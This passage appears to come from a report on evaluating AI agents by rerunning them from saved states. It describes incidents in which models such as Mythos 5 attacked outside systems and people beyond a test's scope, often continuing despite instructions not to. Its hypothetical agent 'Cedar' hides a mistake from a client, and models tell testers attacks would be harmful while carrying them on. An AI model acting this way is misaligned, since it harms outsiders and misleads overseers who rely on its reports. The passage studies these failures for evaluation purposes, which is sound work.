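The result from the solo condition may be the most important one for a long-running agent. Copies changed their answers to unrelated questions after working alone for 30 rounds. A fresh copy of Cedar may therefore be a poor substitute for Cedar after six months of running, even if Cedar never met another agent.

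It's unclear how far this extends to other models. In the first comparison, conversation raised average drift in all five other models, but the increase ranged from 0.09 to 3.1, and each condition had only three runs. For one of the five, the two conditions may have used different versions of the model. In larger follow-up tests, the effect was clear in both scenarios for two models and close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini. Only the main model had the solo control. Nobody has tested whether the drift lasts or whether it affects anything besides questionnaire answers.

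### Reruns from a recorded moment

Copies can also help explain one event in a long record. Suppose Cedar once hid a mistake in a report to its client. The auditor can resample from a saved state by loading everything Cedar had in its context and memory just before Cedar wrote the report, letting it continue, and repeating this 100 times. If Cedar hides the mistake in 70 reruns, the original event was typical of that moment, but if it does so in only 2, the event was a rare accident. The auditor can then change one sentence in the saved text and repeat the reruns to see whether that sentence affects how often Cedar hides the mistake.

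Unlike the reversal designs used with people and with Cedar's weekly reminder, such an experiment starts each rerun from the same state, so nothing carries over from one condition to the next.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) uses this method on the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. One of these models, an internal research model, recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised the company and let it take up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original log alone would have given a much too favourable impression of the model's judgment.

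The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. But if whatever made it continue once would also make it continue the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Longer reruns could help answer this.

Changing the saved text affected how often the model stopped. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening to its reasoning, it stopped 14% of the time, up from 5.5%. The increase may be chance, or it may mean that writing anything into a model's reasoning affects what it does next.

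The starting point can affect the result as much as the edit does. In another test, Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time it was restarted just after its target had gone offline. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns when it was restarted later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, so neither rate measures how readily it gives up in general.

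### The replays by the UK AI Security Institute

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published replays of its most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model shortly before a key step. They gave it a summary of its earlier work instead of the full transcript, and another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

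They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the test. In separate reruns, they asked Mythos 5 about its situation instead of letting it continue, and with about four additions it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they let it continue, it carried on the attack in every rerun they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

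This is strong evidence that, in this state, the model's answers to questions were a poor guide to its actions. The replays are a good reason not to replace long tests with interviews, at least for tasks like this one, even though interviews are much cheaper.

The results of Anthropic's reruns of a different Mythos 5 incident partly match those of Järviniemi and colleagues. Hints that the environment was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm but did not clearly change its actions. However, one unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, while Järviniemi and colleagues' explicit additions had no such effect.

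The position of the information may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the latest output the model saw, while the institute's additions were in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing in the context, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### How often an agent reaches the state

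Reruns estimate how an agent behaves once it is in a given state. How often it behaves that way at work also depends on how often it gets there:

P(act) = P(state 1) × P(act | state 1) + P(state 2) × P(act | state 2) + …

Suppose Cedar hides the mistake in 70% of reruns. If it reaches a similar state in one session out of 200, this adds 0.35 percentage points to the share of sessions in which it hides a mistake. If it reaches such a state in one session out of 10, this adds 7 points. A thousand reruns would reduce the margin of error on the 70% to about 3 points, but they wouldn't measure how often Cedar reaches such a state.

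The replays differ from the original tests in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked in every replay that left out the instruction not to, but had taken unsanctioned actions of any kind in only nine of 43 full runs. If only one of the 43 reached a state like the one in the replays, the rate of such attacks would be about 2% of runs, with an interval from near zero to 12%. Narrowing that interval requires more full runs from the beginning rather than more replays.

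Full runs are expensive, and reaching a rare state may take thousands of them. Engineers who study rare failures often divide the path to a failure into stages. An evaluator might find that 10% of fresh runs leave the intended environment, that 5% of reruns from there begin to target an outsider, and that half of those continue to the end. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 0.25% chance that a fresh run reaches the end. The reruns at each stage have to start from many of the states that earlier runs reached, because any single saved state may be unusual.

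Many reruns from one saved state also count as only one case when the claim is about other states. Anthropic says of its own figures that sampling more answers at the same moments would add little precision because the answers are highly correlated. A better approach is to widen the range of situations, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they built 100 different simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them.

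The institute also restarted other models, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from Mythos 5's summary, and most of them often continued the attack. This shows how they act when given another model's half-finished plan, but not that they would have made the plan themselves. Mythos 5's own reruns have a milder form of this problem. Anthropic warns that a restarted model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains misbehaviour for it to continue.

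### When the restored state isn't the same

A rerun is only as good as the reconstruction, and several things can go wrong:

- **Invented responses.** The model may notice that the outside world is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it suspected a simulation too often. They think Opus 5.5, which did not attack, may have done better partly because it suspected a test of its alignment.
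- **Summaries.** Shortening a transcript can change what a model says about its situation. Late in Anthropic's Mythos 5 transcript, the share of answers that acknowledged real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40% right after one such summary. Restarting from a summary may therefore differ from restarting from the full text.
- **Unnatural edits.** A model may react to a sentence because it looks out of place. The institute's instruction not to attack was in a summary, whereas an operator would normally put it in the prompt, where it might have worked better.
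- **Missing parts.** A saved transcript may not include the agent's memory files, the exact model version or the state of the websites it was using. For Cedar, it would have to include the client's ledger as it was that day.

The first of these is a particular problem with replays, because a model that calls its replay a simulation is correct. In Anthropic's simulated version of its Mythos 5 incident, two newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated, so they might have behaved better on the real internet. But models in the original incidents also said they were in a simulation, and they were on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems reasonable as long as nobody assumes that the rate of harmful behaviour is the same in simulations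 as on the real internet.

An operator can partly check a reconstruction by replaying ordinary moments from the log, without edits, and comparing the results with what the agent did next. If Cedar reported its mistakes at 66% of those moments but reports them in 90% of the reruns, something is missing from the saved state.

### From one model to its training method

The copies and reruns described so far all use existing weights, so their results can support claims about those weights. Developers also want to know whether a training method produces reckless or honest models, and for that question each training run counts as one observation.

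Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have affected its answers to direct questions more than its behaviour on long, difficult tasks. They did not test this. Doing so would require detailed information about the training. Anthropic examined its own training and found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the incidents. It found that such reasoning has become less common across its models, and thinks newer training environments are the reason.

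Comparing successive models can't establish how a particular change in training affects behaviour. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, but each figure describes only one set of weights. Successive models also differ in more than one part of their training. Anthropic has some better evidence from an experiment in which it added alignment environments to training and found less biased reasoning on a new test. How far that result generalises depends on how many training runs Anthropic did with and without those environments.

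Suppose that how often a model reports mistakes varies with the random seed used in training, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among models trained by the same method. A developer trains one model with a new honesty exercise and one without it, and tests 1,000 copies of each. If the exercise does nothing, the two models will still differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. The developer would need about five training runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 10 points.

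Few developers can afford to train ten large models for one comparison. A cheaper option is to save a model before the last stage of training and repeat only that stage, with several seeds for each method. Like other resampling from a saved state, this shows only what happens after that point, which here is the effect of the last stage on that particular model. If a tendency to hide mistakes comes from the earlier training, all ten versions will inherit it, and comparing them won't show how often that training produces it.
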